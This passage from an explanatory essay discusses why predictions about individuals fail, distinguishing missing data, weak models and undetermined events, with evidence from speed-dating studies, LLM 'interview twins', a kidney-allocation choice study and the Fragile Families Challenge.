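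Attraction on a date has three parts. Suppose the average rating is 5 out of 10, that Anna usually rates people a point below average, and that people usually rate Ben two points above it. We would then expect Anna to give Ben a 6. If she gives him a 9, the extra three points reflect how much she likes him in particular. Joel and colleagues used machine learning to predict each part. They could account for 4 to 18 per cent of the variance in how much people tended to like others, and 7 to 27 per cent in how much others tended to like them. They could not predict at all who would especially like whom.

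Ruth's question about the other city has the same structure. Some people are content almost anywhere, and some cities suit nearly everyone. A model might learn both from surveys, but Ruth also wants to know whether this city would suit her in particular. The speed dates suggest this third part may be by far the hardest to predict, even with a long list of facts about both sides. They may also explain why a stranger's report was so useful in Gilbert's speed-dating study. Another woman's rating of a man shows how much women tend to like him, but it doesn't help much in predicting whether he and one particular woman will get on.

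However, choosing a partner on a four-minute date differs greatly from choosing where to live. The questionnaires recorded what the students said about themselves but not how they talked or laughed, which may be what attracts people to each other. Ruth has lived in one town for a long time and may have learned which features of a place matter to her, whereas many of the students probably had little practice choosing partners.

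### Missing data, weak models and events not yet determined

Predictions about individuals could fall short for three reasons:

- **Missing data.** A fact that would improve the prediction already exists, but nobody has recorded it.
- **Weak models.** The data contain the answer, but the model fails to find it.
- **Events not yet determined.** Nothing that is true of the person now settles what will happen.

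Ruth has a clear advantage only in the first case, because she may know the missing fact. If the model is weak, a better one could predict as well as she does. If nothing about her yet settles whether she will be happy in the other city, she can't know either.

The best evidence that data is missing comes from the interview twins, because the same model did much better when it had more information about the same people. Training did not make up for a lack of information. Park and colleagues trained a smaller language model on other participants' answers to the questions it had to predict. It reached 75.2 per cent accuracy with each person's interview and survey answers, but only 62.2 per cent with demographic facts alone. More of the same kind of information helped much less. When the researchers removed a random 80 per cent of each interview, the interview twins' accuracy fell only from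 69.4 to 67.1 per cent. So if facts about Ruth are missing, another hour of the same interview may not bring them out.

Weak models explain some of the failures too. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Showing language models 20 of a person's choices hardly improved their predictions of that person's other choices. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples was right 82 per cent of the time, so the examples contained information that the language models had not used. The smaller model in the interview study reached only 69 per cent before it was trained on other people's answers. A newer model also seems to have improved the results in the latest version of that study. Kinzinger and Hartmann cite a normalised accuracy of 0.86 from an earlier version, compared with about 0.92 now, though the two versions may not have scored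 exactly the same questions.

Better models would probably not have made predictions in the Fragile Families Challenge much more accurate, at least with the same data. The teams used very different methods but made similar predictions, and they tended to be wrong about the same families. However, with only about 2,000 families to learn from, even an excellent method might have missed complicated patterns. Life2vec learned from far more people and outperformed simpler methods, but it predicted a different outcome, so it does not show how much a larger sample would have helped with school grades.

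It is much harder to show that an event was not yet determined, because someone can always reply that a missing fact would have settled it. The failure to predict who would especially like whom could mean that the outcome was still open, since a joke in the second minute of a date may change the rest of it. It could equally mean that data were missing, if how people speak matters more than anything they wrote on a form. Salganik's earlier experiment with songs is better evidence that some outcomes are not determined in advance, since chance early downloads helped decide which songs became popular. The events that Lundberg's families described after the child turned nine are harder to classify. A sudden death may have had causes that a doctor could have found years before, while a chance meeting with a good teacher depended on many other people's decisions.

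Timing offers a rough way to separate the explanations. Interview twins predicted opinions that people already held and had expressed on the same day or soon after, while the Fragile Families teams predicted events up to six years ahead. The twins' predictions were much more accurate, as one would expect if much of a life is still undecided. But the two studies also differed in their questions, data and models. For a fairer comparison, researchers could use one model, with the same facts about people who are about to move house, to predict how satisfied they will be after a month, a year and five years. If the predictions were less accurate for later dates even though people's answers were equally reliable at each date, later events would be the most likely reason. Asking the same people for their own forecasts would also show whether they knew anything about the move that the model lacked.
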